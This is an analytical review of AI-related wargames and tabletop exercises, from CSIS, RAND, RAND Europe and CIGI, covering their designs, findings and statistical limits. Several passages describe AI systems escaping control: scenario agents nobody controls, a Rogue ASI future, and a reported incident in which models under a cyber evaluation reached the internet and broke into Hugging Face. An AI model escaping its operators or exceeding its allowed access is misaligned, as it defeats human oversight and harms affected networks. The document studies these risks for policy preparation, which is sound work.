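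The rulebook went to players before the summit game, so it doesn't include what they chose. An instructor could easily record these choices by photographing the cards at the end of each turn and noting which capabilities players had revealed. Cards that stayed hidden throughout would show which advantages players valued more as secrets than in use. Opponents have to plan without knowing what AI they face, and this uncertainty was the subject of a 2023 experiment.

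### The CSIS experiment

*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Futures Lab at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, describes two tabletop exercises on how people handle a crisis when they don't know how far a nuclear rival relies on AI. The exercises took place in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security.

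The players led Green State, which has a treaty with a small ally, Orange State. Orange has a maritime dispute with Purple State, Green's rival. Green and Purple both have nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike. The researchers invented the countries so that players would be less likely to apply their opinions of China or Russia. They randomly assigned players to two groups, which met in separate rooms with a facilitator. Both groups received the same military balance and the same aim of deterring Purple while limiting the risk of a wider war.

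The groups' packets differed only in the intelligence estimate. One group knew how Purple's AI compared with Green's, while the other knew that Purple had AI but not how Purple used it. The players did not know that the researchers had scripted all of Purple's moves beforehand, or that Purple would escalate no matter what the players did.

In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24. The menu had six options of each type (diplomatic, informational, military and economic), graded from 1 (mild) to 6 (severe).

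Purple then fired about 40 cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange. Half got through, killing up to 20 Orange personnel and four Green advisers. Players had to choose a military response and say which part of Purple's battle network to attack. A battle network links a country's sensors, communications, data processing, commanders and weapons.

In the third round, Purple struck across the region. It hit Green's intelligence satellites, early-warning radars and bomber bases, destroyed a tenth of Green's air and naval forces, and threatened to use nuclear weapons. Players again chose a military response and a target in the network. Throughout the game, they rated the risk that their choices would lead to nuclear escalation, from 1 (none) to 6 (a large nuclear attack on civilians).

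| Round | Measure | Rival's AI known | Rival's AI unknown | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kinds of response | Every player combined at least two | Every player combined at least two | No |
| 1 | Severity of responses | 10 at level 1; 14 at level 3 | 4 at level 1; 23 at level 3 | No |
| 2 and 3 | Part of the network attacked | Mainly processing and decisions | Mainly weapons | No |
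| 2 | Retaliation expected | Limited, conventional | Limited, conventional | No |
| 3 | Retaliation expected | Conventional strike on nuclear forces | Conventional strike on nuclear forces | No |
| 3 | Military response | Limited strikes | Stronger strikes, without nuclear weapons | Yes |

CSIS's main conclusion is that AI had no observable effect on strategy. Players in both rooms combined diplomacy with other kinds of pressure and looked for ways to calm the crisis.

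Their discussions show more about how they understood the rival's AI. Both groups wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and similar systems to the region. They worried that Purple's automated warning systems might mistake this for preparation for war, but thought the information was worth the risk. Players who knew about Purple's AI expected it to notice mild signals. The others preferred moderate pressure to test how Purple reacted, and put more effort into diplomacy.

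In the later rounds, players who knew about the AI discussed attacking Purple's decision-making to slow the crisis. They were wary of hitting data centres, which often share a site with civilian power and telecommunications. Some players in the other group feared that cutting Purple's communications would leave its AI with old information and make its advice worse. That group preferred to destroy weapons to show resolve quickly and visibly.

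Players saw the plan to attack the rival's decision-making as a way to give human leaders more time. But CSIS warns that blinding a nuclear power could set off a "dead hand", a system like the Soviet one that can launch nuclear weapons quickly and automatically. The game could not show which effect was more likely, because Purple's next move was scripted.

### Why no observed effect is different from no effect

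A difference between two groups is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one that large, usually defined as less than 5% of the time. If a difference isn't significant, the groups may be alike, or the study may have been too small to detect how they differ.

With 29 players, the second possibility is serious. Suppose the groups had 14 and 15 members, and about half of each chose a particular response. The measured difference would be close to zero, with a 95% margin of error of about 36 percentage points in either direction. Even if ignorance of the rival's AI raised the share of officials choosing a harsh response by 33 percentage points, an experiment of this size might not detect it. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take about 190 players in each group. Larger games are possible, as Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) recruited 580 players for a wargame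 on cyber operations and nuclear forces in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*.

The effective sample was probably even smaller than 29, because people in the same room heard one another's arguments, and one persuasive senior officer could have swayed half a group.

To show that AI makes no important difference, the researchers would first have to specify how large a difference would matter to a government, perhaps 10 points, and then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. CSIS did not do this and acknowledges that it needs more observations. Its statement that AI "does not pose risks on its own" therefore goes well beyond the results.

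The experiment could not measure how AI itself affects a crisis, because both groups faced a rival with AI and differed only in what they knew about its AI. CSIS suggests that future experiments add a group facing a rival without AI.

The differences that did appear call for the same caution. In the first round, level 3 responses made up 36% of choices in the group that knew about the AI and 60% in the other group. If every choice were independent, chance would produce a gap that wide only about one time in 20 to 30. But each player made three choices, so the choices may not be independent, and a gap could have appeared at any of six levels, which makes a chance finding more likely. The percentages also imply about 77 choices, but 29 players making three each would produce 87, and CSIS does not explain the shortfall.

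The stronger strikes in the third round were the only significant result among the six comparisons in the table. If there were no real effects, six independent tests would still have about a 26% chance of producing at least one significant result. The players' explanation is still plausible. Those who didn't understand Purple's AI argued that they should "escalate to de-escalate", using force to make up for what they didn't know. Anyone who repeats the experiment should name this as the main comparison beforehand.

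### The results side by side

| Game | What the AI does | Who decides the rival's moves | What players did |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, published 2020 | Operates forces at machine speed | Other players | Changed autonomy settings to show resolve; the conflict escalated unintentionally |
| CSIS, 2023 | Supports the rival's sensors, analysis and decisions | A script | Followed similar strategies whether or not they knew about it; struck harder late in the crisis if they didn't |
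| Hoover, American side | Selects targets and can fire for a carrier group | A script | Gave similar orders whatever its accuracy or the crew's training |
| Hoover, Chinese side, 2025 | Same task for a Chinese force | A script | Kept a human in the loop in every group |
| REAIM | Adds abilities to units | Other players | No published record |

The RAND and CSIS games tested different things, so their results are less contradictory than they seem. RAND let machines act and observed the conflict that followed. In the CSIS game, Purple's AI never fired or misread anything on its own, so its speed could not take the crisis out of the players' control. A game with a fixed script also cannot show whether a crisis would escalate, only how forcefully players would respond to an escalation the designers had already chosen.

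The presence of a live opponent may also explain why RAND's players used autonomy as a signal while Hoover's groups were so cautious about it. Players who loosen their control over a weapon against a scripted rival accept the risk of an accident and gain only speed, because a show of resolve can't change the rival's behavior. Against live opponents, they might also gain a reputation for resolve.

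The objectives in the briefings encouraged restraint too. In Hoover's exercise, the president listed avoiding escalation as a priority, and CSIS told players in their packet to limit the risk of a wider war. War on the Rocks found that AI players behaved differently when their objective changed, and people may too.

The games also count escalation differently. In RAND's game, the escalation included deaths. CSIS graded responses by severity and asked players separately about nuclear risk. Lamparth and colleagues labelled each action aggressive or de-escalatory, and acknowledged that the labels were subjective. In the second half of their game, only diplomacy and economic incentives count as de-escalatory, while gathering foreign intelligence and acting to preserve the status quo count as aggressive. In the first half, letting the AI fire by itself gets the same label as leaving both targeting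 and firing to people. The combined score doesn't distinguish these two orders, so a researcher who wants to know whether delegation leads to escalation has to look at each order separately.

Hoover's third random variation, China's response to the misfire, did affect the human teams' choices. Some teams learned that China had claimed control of the seas and airspace around Taiwan. Others learned that it had condemned the shooting but called for calm, and that its boats had withdrawn from the carrier group. Players may respond more to what a rival does than to technical facts about a weapon. The CSIS results are consistent with this because Purple behaved identically towards both groups, but with 29 players they add little support.

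### What an instructor can teach from these games

An instructor can present escalation at machine speed as a danger that RAND's players encountered, but should add that nobody has shown how often it would happen. The CSIS experiment is most useful for asking students what they would do differently if they did not know how a rival used AI. Students who would strike harder should have to explain how force would make up for the missing information. Neither game justifies telling officers that AI stabilises crises or makes war more likely.

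To teach delegation, an instructor can report that every group in the 2025 Hoover session kept a human in the loop, then have students try that role. One student could receive 30 cards describing approaching boats and aircraft, each with the AI's recommendation, and have five minutes to approve or reject them. If six recommendations are wrong and the student approves five of those, the class has a better basis for discussing human control than a vote would provide. The instructor makes up the number of errors, so the result is not evidence about any real system.

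A class with more time could test whether players use AI autonomy as a signal. Some groups would make Hoover's first decision against a scripted China, others against a live Chinese team that cannot see how much autonomy they give the AI, and the rest against a live Chinese team that can. If groups give the AI more autonomy only when the other team can see it, they are probably using it to send a message. The instructor can then ask the Chinese team what message it received.

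Exercises need a separate case for nuclear forces, because human approval of each shot may not be a sufficient safeguard. Stephen Herzog, a specialist in nuclear weapons policy, described one such case to Vox. In it, the United States tries to destroy a Chinese target with a conventionally armed long-range missile, but the launch fails. An AI battle management system then reassigns the target to a submarine close to the Chinese coast. The choice is efficient, but it leaves China seconds instead of minutes to work out whether it is under nuclear attack. An officer could approve the shot without noticing this. In an exercise, the instructor can present the reassignment to the American team as a routine recommendation, wait for its decision, and then tell it how much warning time China has lost.

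Any of these lessons may soon be out of date. The CSIS players met in early 2023, when few officials had worked with modern AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that AI's effect on stability may change as people learn about it and gain experience with it. Schneider told Vox that her game has lately felt "a little bit less like science fiction". Players who use AI every day might delegate more because they are used to it, or less because they have seen it fail. Organisers can ask players about their experience with AI before the game and record the answers beside each player's choices.

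## What players decide in AGI crises

Players in Hoover's game decided how much freedom to give a carrier group's AI. In the crises below, players advise a president or sit in a cabinet, and they face larger decisions. They consider whether to sabotage a rival's AI system, back an American AI company with public money, or ask Beijing for help. Most of the results come from RAND's two-hour, fixed-script exercises, so they show what players recommended but not whether the recommendations would have worked.

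### A rival's sudden lead

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in which players had to judge technical claims they could not check. Players face China's 12-month AGI programme in the first turn and an American company's claim to AGI, with a request for government support, in the second. Both give them reason to hurry. China's claim is implicit in its timetable, since a 12-month plan makes sense only if Chinese engineers know roughly how to build AGI.

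Players also debated what was holding American companies back. They often recommended investment and looser energy regulation, and saw a chance to give AI laboratories access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. But a model trained on classified data may reveal some of it, and model theft was among the most common events in Intelligence Rising.

Players disagreed mainly about first-mover advantage, the idea that the first state to reach AGI gains a lead that others cannot close. Those who believed in it wanted a more aggressive response, fast enough that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures. They were also more willing to consider options that might help American AI development but make a crisis with China harder to contain. Players' estimates of how much time they had depended on what they meant by "AGI", so two people could disagree about the deadline without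 realising that they were defining the term differently.

Players also disagreed about which danger was greater. Those most worried about falling behind China wanted to speed up American progress or hold back China's, while those most worried about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an entente, an understanding between rivals. A player can have both worries, and so have reasons both to race and to stop.

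In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage is itself dangerous because it drives an all-out race. They recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter enemy forces that use AI, whatever course the technology takes. A committee could adopt this strategy before knowing whether the advantage is real. The strategy does not settle how to respond to a company's immediate request for support, but RAND could add it to the staff's options in a later run and see whether the players who wanted to race still did.

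### Cyber Surprise and the urge to strike first

Cyber Surprise gives the rival a more concrete lead. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter account of RAND's findings, describes six sessions in 2025 with RAND analysts, outside experts and, in some cases, former senior national security officials. In the scenario, US intelligence discovers that China has a system called LING MAO, which automates the analysis, writing and repair of software. As it comes online, American spies start losing long-standing access to Chinese networks because the weaknesses they relied on are disappearing at unprecedented speed.

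Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturers, banks and telecommunications companies. Taiwan suffers severe disruption just before a typhoon that threatens its chip production. The evidence points to Beijing but isn't conclusive. China may have ordered the attacks, its AI may have escaped its operators' control, or someone else may be exploiting the confusion.

Many players argued for aggressive countermeasures, according to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*. They proposed sabotaging LING MAO or exploiting their remaining access before it vanished, and some raised the possibility of stealing the model. Several described the choice as "use-it-or-lose-it". Yet they had no reliable intelligence about what the system could do or how far comparable American models had progressed. The account gives no numbers, so "many" could mean most players or a vocal group in each session.

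The script encouraged this reaction. Players learned at the start that they were losing access, so any delay would leave them with less. The first warning sign also had an innocent explanation, since a government that repairs its own networks is doing what Washington would like American companies to do.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the speed of the loss matters. Suppose LING MAO is either preparing an attack that would do 100 points of damage to the United States or only repairing Chinese networks, and analysts will know which in a week. Sabotaging the system now would prevent the attack, but if the system is harmless, sabotage would start a conflict that does 40 points of damage.

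| Chance that access survives the week | Sabotage now is better if the chance of an attack exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 29% |
| 50% | 44% |
| 90% | 80% |

A player who estimates the danger at 35% should strike in the first row and wait in the other two. Organisers could therefore run the scenario twice, once with access disappearing within days and once with it disappearing over several months. If players want to strike in both versions, something other than the short deadline persuaded them.

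### Systems nobody controls

Loss of control is one of three possible explanations in Cyber Surprise, while in Robot Insurgency investigators confirm it in the second turn. RAND has pooled results on the subject from 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026. The games used five scenarios: Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, Business and Civil Society, European Energy, and Geopolitics of Energy on the Korean Peninsula. RAND says players were preparing for a period when "social legitimacy, economic stability, and technical control might collapse".

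That is a much wider problem than a runaway AI system. The breadth is realistic, because officials would probably notice a power cut or a banking failure first and only later learn that such a system had caused it. But it makes the pooled results harder to use. Advice that suits both an energy crisis in Korea and a cyberattack on American banks may suit any emergency, so a ministry still has to work out what is different when no human can call off the attack.

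In Robot Insurgency, Smith and colleagues report that players wanted to be able to analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, judge the threat it posed and develop countermeasures, but were unsure who could do this. Many pointed out that most AI talent works in the private sector, and the government would see little of the agents' behaviour unless the owners of the affected networks shared what they knew. A committee may therefore have the legal power to order a response but be unable to tell whether it is working.

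In the Viral Uplift scenario, people misuse AI models to design a virus, which escapes by accident and causes a pandemic while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Shenk and colleagues found that players in the ten runs ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as the most important capability to build. This ranking is unsurprising given the pandemic in the scenario, but it is also sensible, because such a system would detect an outbreak whether it was caused by AI misuse, nature or a laboratory accident.

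Players also debated whether AI was a "force multiplier" or a "game changer" for biological threats. If AI mainly helps people who already have laboratories and training, intelligence agencies can focus on fairly few suspects. If it lets newcomers build biological weapons, there may be too many to follow, and restricting the models becomes more attractive. But restrictions also hinder legitimate research, and players struggled to balance security against scientific and commercial progress.

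### Attacks that exploit distrust of AI

An adversary may be able to take advantage of public anger about AI even if its own AI systems are no better. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games played between June 2025 and April 2026. The players, who acted as the Principals Committee, included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers. In the scenario, China runs an influence campaign that exploits Americans' grievances about AI safety and jobs lost to AI. The campaign then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure.

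Players had trouble distinguishing between protest, foreign influence, cyber intrusion and physical attack quickly enough to respond. They thought ordinary diplomatic, economic and cyber measures might not be enough. The committee could easily make matters worse by calling a genuine protest a Chinese operation, which would confirm what the protesters already believe about officials. But waiting for proof would give saboteurs more time to reach the next data centre.

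RAND reports that players thought the adversary's messages worked because the people receiving them already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the messages were convincing. This is plausible, but the players acted as a cabinet committee, nobody played the public, and the scenario's writers had built the grievances into the premise. An experiment that showed the messages to people with different levels of trust would be a better test. The finding that federal and state officials coordinate poorly has the same problem. Organisers who want to study that relationship could include a governor, either at the table or by phone.

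RAND recommends treating public trust as a national security priority, with worker retraining, AI education and credible safety commitments from companies. These measures could all help, but making a security committee responsible for public trust may encourage it to see critics of AI as tools of an enemy. A facilitator can test for this by giving players a list of protest groups, only some of which have foreign support, and asking what the government may do about each.

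Twenty-six games on economic disruption, held between April 2025 and May 2026, dealt with the grievances themselves. Players in nearly every game warned that AGI could displace workers faster than retraining or unemployment programmes could respond, according to RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*. They also found no easy choice between adopting AI quickly to keep up with China, which could worsen unrest at home, and slowing down, which could cause the United States to lose economic and geopolitical ground.

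One weakness of playing each crisis separately is that a group voting to accelerate in Two Moonshots never has to deal with the workers displaced in Societal Warfare. If the same people played both scenarios in that order in one afternoon, organizers could see whether they still supported their first decision.

### What European officials were asked to decide

RAND has also pooled 17 games played between October 2025 and February 2026, either in Europe or with European scenarios. They cover the issues Europe would face and the capabilities and playbooks it would need. Because some games were included only for their scenario, the set is a poor basis for claims about how Europeans think.

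Three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France are better for that purpose. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each exercise, 15 to 20 officials played members of a cabinet (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*).

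In the first turn, criminals are using an advanced model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' own government has publicly backed and funded its developer. In the second turn, a competing open-weight model appears with the same capabilities and few safety constraints. Anyone can download it and run it on their own computers, so the government's influence over FlowGPT's developer is now of little use.

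Officials debated at length whether the attacks were a national crisis. They had no trustworthy way to assess FlowGPT themselves and had to rely on its developer's account of the risks. Acting against the developer would also have meant admitting that oversight had failed and damaging a company the state had treated as a strategic asset. Cyber Surprise is the closest American comparison.

| | Cyber Surprise | FlowGPT |
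|---|---|---|
| Who has the AI | China | A company the players' government funded |
| Who attacks | Unknown, with China the main suspect | Criminals |
| Major question | Whether to act before access disappears | Whether this is a national crisis |
| Proposed action | Sabotage the system, exploit remaining access or steal the model | Restrict access to the model, harden infrastructure or simulate attacks on it |
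| Wanted beforehand | Intelligence on AI systems; playbooks for infrastructure, the economy and allies | Crisis thresholds, independent testing and a review of cyber defences |

The Europeans gave more attention to thresholds, oversight of a domestic developer and international rules that could take effect quickly, while the Americans gave more to China and the balance of power. Much of this difference comes from the scripts rather than from national character. The European script included no hostile state that officials could sabotage, and in the American script no domestic company was to blame. Both groups wanted similar things when they faced the question of how a government can find out what an AI model does.

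Swapping the scenarios would make the comparison fairer. A German cabinet could respond to LING MAO, and an American committee could discover that criminals were exploiting a model the Pentagon had paid for. FlowGPT would make a good sequel to Two Moonshots, because an American government that agrees to support its leading AI company may later be in the European officials' position.

### Canada's five futures

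The Canadian exercise was broader than any of these because participants considered several futures instead of one crisis. About 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. They spoke under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not say who said it.

CIGI built the Canadian futures from three uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, how reliably people can control it, and how many developers are near the frontier. Three of the futures involve artificial superintelligence (ASI), which far exceeds human abilities.

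| Future in 2030 | What AI is like | Main risk | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Little better than today's, but easier to control | Criminal and terrorist misuse | Promote adoption; strengthen cyber defences |
| Precarious Precipice | Advanced but short of AGI, and mostly controllable | People gradually lose their part in decisions | Manage disruption; coordinate regulation |
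| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable ASIs | Very fast, AI-driven war | International cooperation to reduce the risk of conflict |
| Hyperpower | One controllable ASI | Global tyranny | International cooperation to make ASI serve humanity |
| Rogue ASI | At least one ASI that nobody can control | Human extinction | International cooperation to prevent its development |

The three ASI futures look hardest for Canada to prepare for, judging by the right-hand column. Canada can improve its cyber defences and retrain its workers, but the responses to superintelligence all depend on other governments. CIGI says that avoiding the worst risks will probably require cooperation among all governments with jurisdiction over the most advanced AI companies. If the leading powers refuse, it recommends that other countries lay the foundations for agreements those powers could join later. Rogue ASI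 is the most difficult case because the suggested response works only if governments act before it happens. Players in Robot Insurgency reached a similar view of much less capable agents once they saw how far the agents had spread.

Preparing for one future can also interfere with preparing for another. Rapid adoption makes sense if AI progress stalls, but in the Precarious Precipice scenario it may hasten the loss of human judgement. To try to address both futures, CIGI recommends promoting reliable, controllable tools while identifying areas, such as launching nuclear missiles, where governments may need to limit AI.

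CIGI suggests that states consider protocols for "scaled and predictable sabotage and retaliation" to reduce the risk of sudden escalation. It cites a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang for deterrence in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI. The players in Cyber Surprise who wanted to attack LING MAO had no such protocol, so Beijing could not have told whether the sabotage was a limited warning or the start of a war. Such a protocol would help only if each side could also tell who had carried out an attack, and in several of these games the players could not.

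### How many games stand behind the patterns

The exercises produced many of the same complaints, but some published results probably count the same games twice.

| Exercise or set of results | Dates | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian futures | 26 March 2025 | 1 |
| Robot Insurgency | From spring 2025 | 4 |
| Two Moonshots | Published October 2025 | 6 |
| Cyber Surprise | 2025 | 6 |
| Viral Uplift | Published April 2026 | 10 |
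| Societal Warfare | June 2025–April 2026 | 7 |
| Loss of control, five scenarios | June 2025–February 2026 | 26 |
| Economic and societal impacts, two scenarios | April 2025–May 2026 | 26 |
| European games | October 2025–February 2026 | 17 |
| Germany, the Netherlands and France | Published July 2026 | 3 |

Without the Canadian workshop and the three cabinet exercises, the game counts add up to 102, but some games are counted more than once. Cyber Surprise has its own results and is also part of the loss-of-control set. Business and Civil Society appears in both sets of 26, and the European Energy games may well be among the 17 European ones. A recommendation that appears in three RAND publications may therefore be based partly on the same discussion. RAND's staff also wrote the scenarios, and its analysts were often among the players.

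### What recurs, and what the scripts contributed

Slow attribution resulted as much from how the scenarios were written in Cyber Surprise and Societal Warfare as it did in Robot Insurgency. In the FlowGPT exercises, where criminals are responsible according to the script, Shamir and colleagues do not list attribution among the issues that dominated the discussion.

Attribution is still a problem. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an incident that became public in July 2026, in which OpenAI models undergoing a cyber evaluation got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a popular online AI community. OpenAI revealed what its models had done. If the company had been slower or less candid, investigators might have spent their first days looking for a hostile state.

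Players' ignorance of frontier systems, the most advanced AI models, is also partly built into the scenarios. Two Moonshots depends on claims that no player can verify, and the European cabinets had no independent assessment of FlowGPT. But the economic games, which were mainly about jobs, taxes and corporate power, led RAND to the same recommendation, that governments learn to evaluate models themselves instead of relying on AI laboratories' reports. That makes the finding somewhat stronger, though it may still reflect a belief RAND's analysts already held. Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025), in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, another RAND publication, also call for more AI expertise in government and more wargaming.

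The demand for playbooks is the weakest of the recurring findings. RAND's notetakers have a heading for playbooks to fill, so any run is likely to produce some. Players may also be unaware of plans that exist. Before an exercise, an organiser could collect the relevant departments' emergency plans, then note each time the group requests something those plans already cover. Requests the plans don't cover are real gaps, and the rest show that officials need to be told about their own plans.

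Dependence on companies is harder to dismiss as a product of the exercise design, because companies do own the leading models and most of the networks. It also appears outside RAND's series, in a tabletop exercise that CSIS ran for members of two House committees on 21 July 2026. In the scenario, China in effect quarantines Taiwan. Suspected Chinese hackers have also begun targeting ports, freight railways and airports that US forces might need (Defense One, 2026). Lawmakers had to decide which networks to defend first, how closely to work with the private operators, and whether moving US forces would deter China or escalate the crisis. The organisers put the operators on the agenda, but any realistic version of this crisis would have to include them.

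Exercises are more useful here when players say what the government would offer or threaten. In Two Moonshots, the government could offer data and investment. A suggestion from the European exercises was to use public funding and procurement to obtain information from developers. That leverage works best before the money is spent, and it has no effect on an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

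Weak coordination with allies is the finding that an exercise's design can most easily produce by accident. Every player in a Principals Committee represents the same government, so allies come up only as governments the committee ought to call. In the European exercises, international negotiations were too slow for the crisis, but each session had only one national cabinet, so the delay came from the script or the players' expectations. Organisers could have the French and German cabinets play at the same time and let them telephone each other. This would show whether coordination fails because the allies disagree, lack a secure line or forget to call.

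### What divides the players

Disagreements within a session are often more informative than points every group agrees on. All the players have heard the same briefing, so the briefing alone cannot explain why one wants to sabotage a Chinese system and another wants to call Beijing.

Whether players escalate or cooperate depends largely on who they think controls the AI. After investigators in Robot Insurgency confirmed that nobody controlled it, every group wanted a channel to China. In Cyber Surprise, loss of control was only a possibility, and many players favoured aggressive action against China's system. The scenarios differ in too many other ways for this comparison to be a proper test. Cyber Surprise could test this better by telling half the groups at the end that China ordered the attacks and the other half that LING MAO acted alone, then asking whether they would withdraw any of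 their earlier orders. Sabotage would be hard to undo, and it might have destroyed the evidence that Beijing needed to regain control.

Players also disagree about what to disclose. European officials debated whether to keep threat intelligence within a small circle of trusted allies or share it widely, even with potential adversaries. Wide sharing helps more defenders, and an open-weight model threatens hospitals in Beijing as well as Berlin. But sharing widely can also show attackers which weaknesses remain and reveal how the intelligence was collected. For domestic warnings, giving specific, practical information to the people most exposed proved more useful in the European exercises than either silence or a general alarm.

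Secrecy can also protect the people who choose it. In the FlowGPT scenario, a minister who argues for silence may be keeping information from criminals, or may be hiding that the government paid for the model the criminals are using. A facilitator can ask every player who wants to withhold something to list who would benefit from knowing it and who would be embarrassed. If the second list is longer, the group should probably publish.

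## Testing what an exercise taught and how far its results hold

Organisers need one kind of evidence to show that players learned and another to show that the results apply outside the game. Officials can learn a great deal from a scenario that never happens, and a game can predict a government's decision without teaching its players anything. A feedback form mainly records whether people enjoyed the day, so it provides neither kind of evidence.

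### A test of what players learned

Suppose 24 officials want to play the three-hour air-defence exercise, which has room for 12. The ministry draws lots. Twelve officials play, while the other 12 spend three hours on a briefing about the same facts and play a few months later. Drawing lots stops the keenest people from all ending up in the first group, and the briefing shows whether the game taught more than a cheaper alternative. The test has four parts:

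1. Before the session, everyone reads a one-page case and writes an order. The case might concern an AI system that could reroute supply convoys without asking a dispatcher.
2. Straight afterwards, everyone writes an order for a second case. Half the officials get the two cases in reverse order, because one may be easier than the other.
3. Six weeks later, everyone gets a new problem that looks different but calls for the same judgement, such as whether an AI system may cut people off from a military network when it suspects an intruder.
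4. Six months later, the organisers check whether any plan has changed.

Markers score each order without knowing who played. They check whether it states what the system may do, where and for how long, and who can withdraw permission. They also check whether the official noticed what the system's trials had left out. At least one case should describe a system that deserves the authority, because otherwise an exercise that only made people suspicious of AI would seem to have improved their judgement.

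In an invented example, the players' average score rises from 5 to 8 out of 12, and the briefing group's rises from 5 to 6.5. The players gained 3 points, but the game's advantage over the briefing is only 1.5. To compare this advantage with results from other courses, researchers calculate an effect size by dividing it by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's scores vary. If the standard deviation is 2.5 points, the effect size is 0.6, which means the average player did better than about 73% of the briefing group.

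But with 12 people in each group, the 95% margin of error is about 2.1 points in either direction, so the game may have added nothing. Reducing the margin to one point takes about 50 people per group, or roughly four rounds of the same test. It probably takes a few more rounds, because people who play together also learn from one another.

The check on plans works best if, before they leave, players name a document they want changed, its owner, and the change they want. The document might be the list of people to call when a supplier's AI system fails. Six months later, someone asks the owner whether the change happened and whether it would have happened without the exercise.

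*Wargaming Needs AI. The Department of War Isn’t Ready*, by the American advocacy group ARI, describes a Pentagon wargame in which the invited generals and under-secretaries send substitutes, the players go home impressed, and the report gets lost among other documents. ARI does not say how common this is, and it is campaigning for a new wargaming office. It also makes a more specific complaint that is easier to check, that the department neither analyses the overall impact of its wargames nor requires standard reports of their insights, costs and outcomes. ARI also warns of "negative learning", in which players take false lessons from an imperfect exercise.

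No one appears to have published a test like the one above for an AGI exercise. Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that later work would report evaluations with players of Intelligence Rising. They also point to teaching games in other fields, including cybersecurity training. Those games make it plausible that players learn from Intelligence Rising, but don't show how much. One of the game's two stated purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic and existential risks from AI. An organiser with that aim might count more worried players as a success, but a frightening story can worry people without improving their judgement. A better evaluation would also test whether players can explain one of the risks and give the best argument against it.

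Girven says RAND's exercises reveal "how decision quality changes as the pace of technology accelerates". RAND would have to score the decisions to show this, but the notetakers in the procedure Smith and colleagues describe record issues, capabilities and playbooks instead.

### Role-play as a way to forecast decisions

Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, had its executives role-play the managers of competing generators to find out how a new market would behave. The executives ignored the results because they were so different from what they had believed. They then tried game theory, which was "no help at all", and later found that the role-play had been right.

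*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) tells this story and then tests the idea on six real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and a steel company's investment decision. Forecasters chose from a list of three to six possible decisions. One group, mostly students, read about a conflict and used their own judgement. A second group consisted of 21 game theorists. A third group, also mostly students, role-played the conflicts. Each role-player read about their own role first and then about the conflict. They met as the opposing parties or as members of one board, and their decision became the forecast.

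| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest over government support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| Proposal for a distribution deal | 33% | 5% | 31% | 75% |
| American football players' pay | 25% | 27% | 29% | 60% |
| Steel company's investment | 33% | 29% | 22% | 59% |
| Drug company's policy on a harmful product | 20% | 34% | 84% | 76% |
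| Nurses' pay | 33% | 68% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 27% | 28% | 37% | 64% |

In five of the six conflicts, most role-play groups reached the same decision as the real parties. An organiser who ran several groups and took the majority answer would therefore have been right about five of the six.

The result held in a follow-up with eight conflicts, five of them from earlier research. In *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, Green (2004) reports that 62% of role-play forecasts were correct, compared with 31% for game theorists and 32% for students using their own judgement. The game theorists no longer had a small advantage over unaided judgement.

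Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, replied that the first study was too favorable to game theory. In the drug company's case, only the board was present and nobody played its opponents. Without that case, the game theorists were right 28% of the time, no better than chance, and the role-players were right 61% of the time. The reply is not fully independent, because Armstrong and his colleagues had collected 119 of Green's 158 role-play forecasts.

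The study may also have tested little game theory. Green wrote to 558 addresses and received forecasts from 21 people. Five economics students read the game theorists' explanations and rated the use of game theory in them at 2.2 out of 10 on average. Green replies that people who had more experience of game theory, or who spent longer on a forecast, did no better. Even so, the study mainly compares role-play with educated guesses.

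It is less certain whether role-play predicts better than specialists do. In Armstrong's earlier review, 56% of 143 role-play predictions were correct, compared with 16% of 172 predictions from unaided "expert" opinion. But most of the unaided judges' forecasts in Green's data came from Armstrong's studies, and Green says these judges had no special knowledge of the conflicts. Armstrong's review also concludes that role-play predicts best when two parties in conflict respond to a large change.

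An AGI crisis would be a large change, but RAND's committee game has players on only one side. The closest case in Green's study is the drug company's board, whose members had a common purpose. Role-play forecast that case well, and the game theorists did slightly better. A committee game may therefore predict what a committee will do when its interests are clear, but the evidence is stronger for games in which people play both sides. Matrix games with a live opponent fit that description.

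Green's descriptions also came from neutral, informed observers of real events, whereas the organisers of an AGI exercise invent the facts about the technology. As in a matrix game, players' choices may help predict how governments would act, but not the AI's capabilities.

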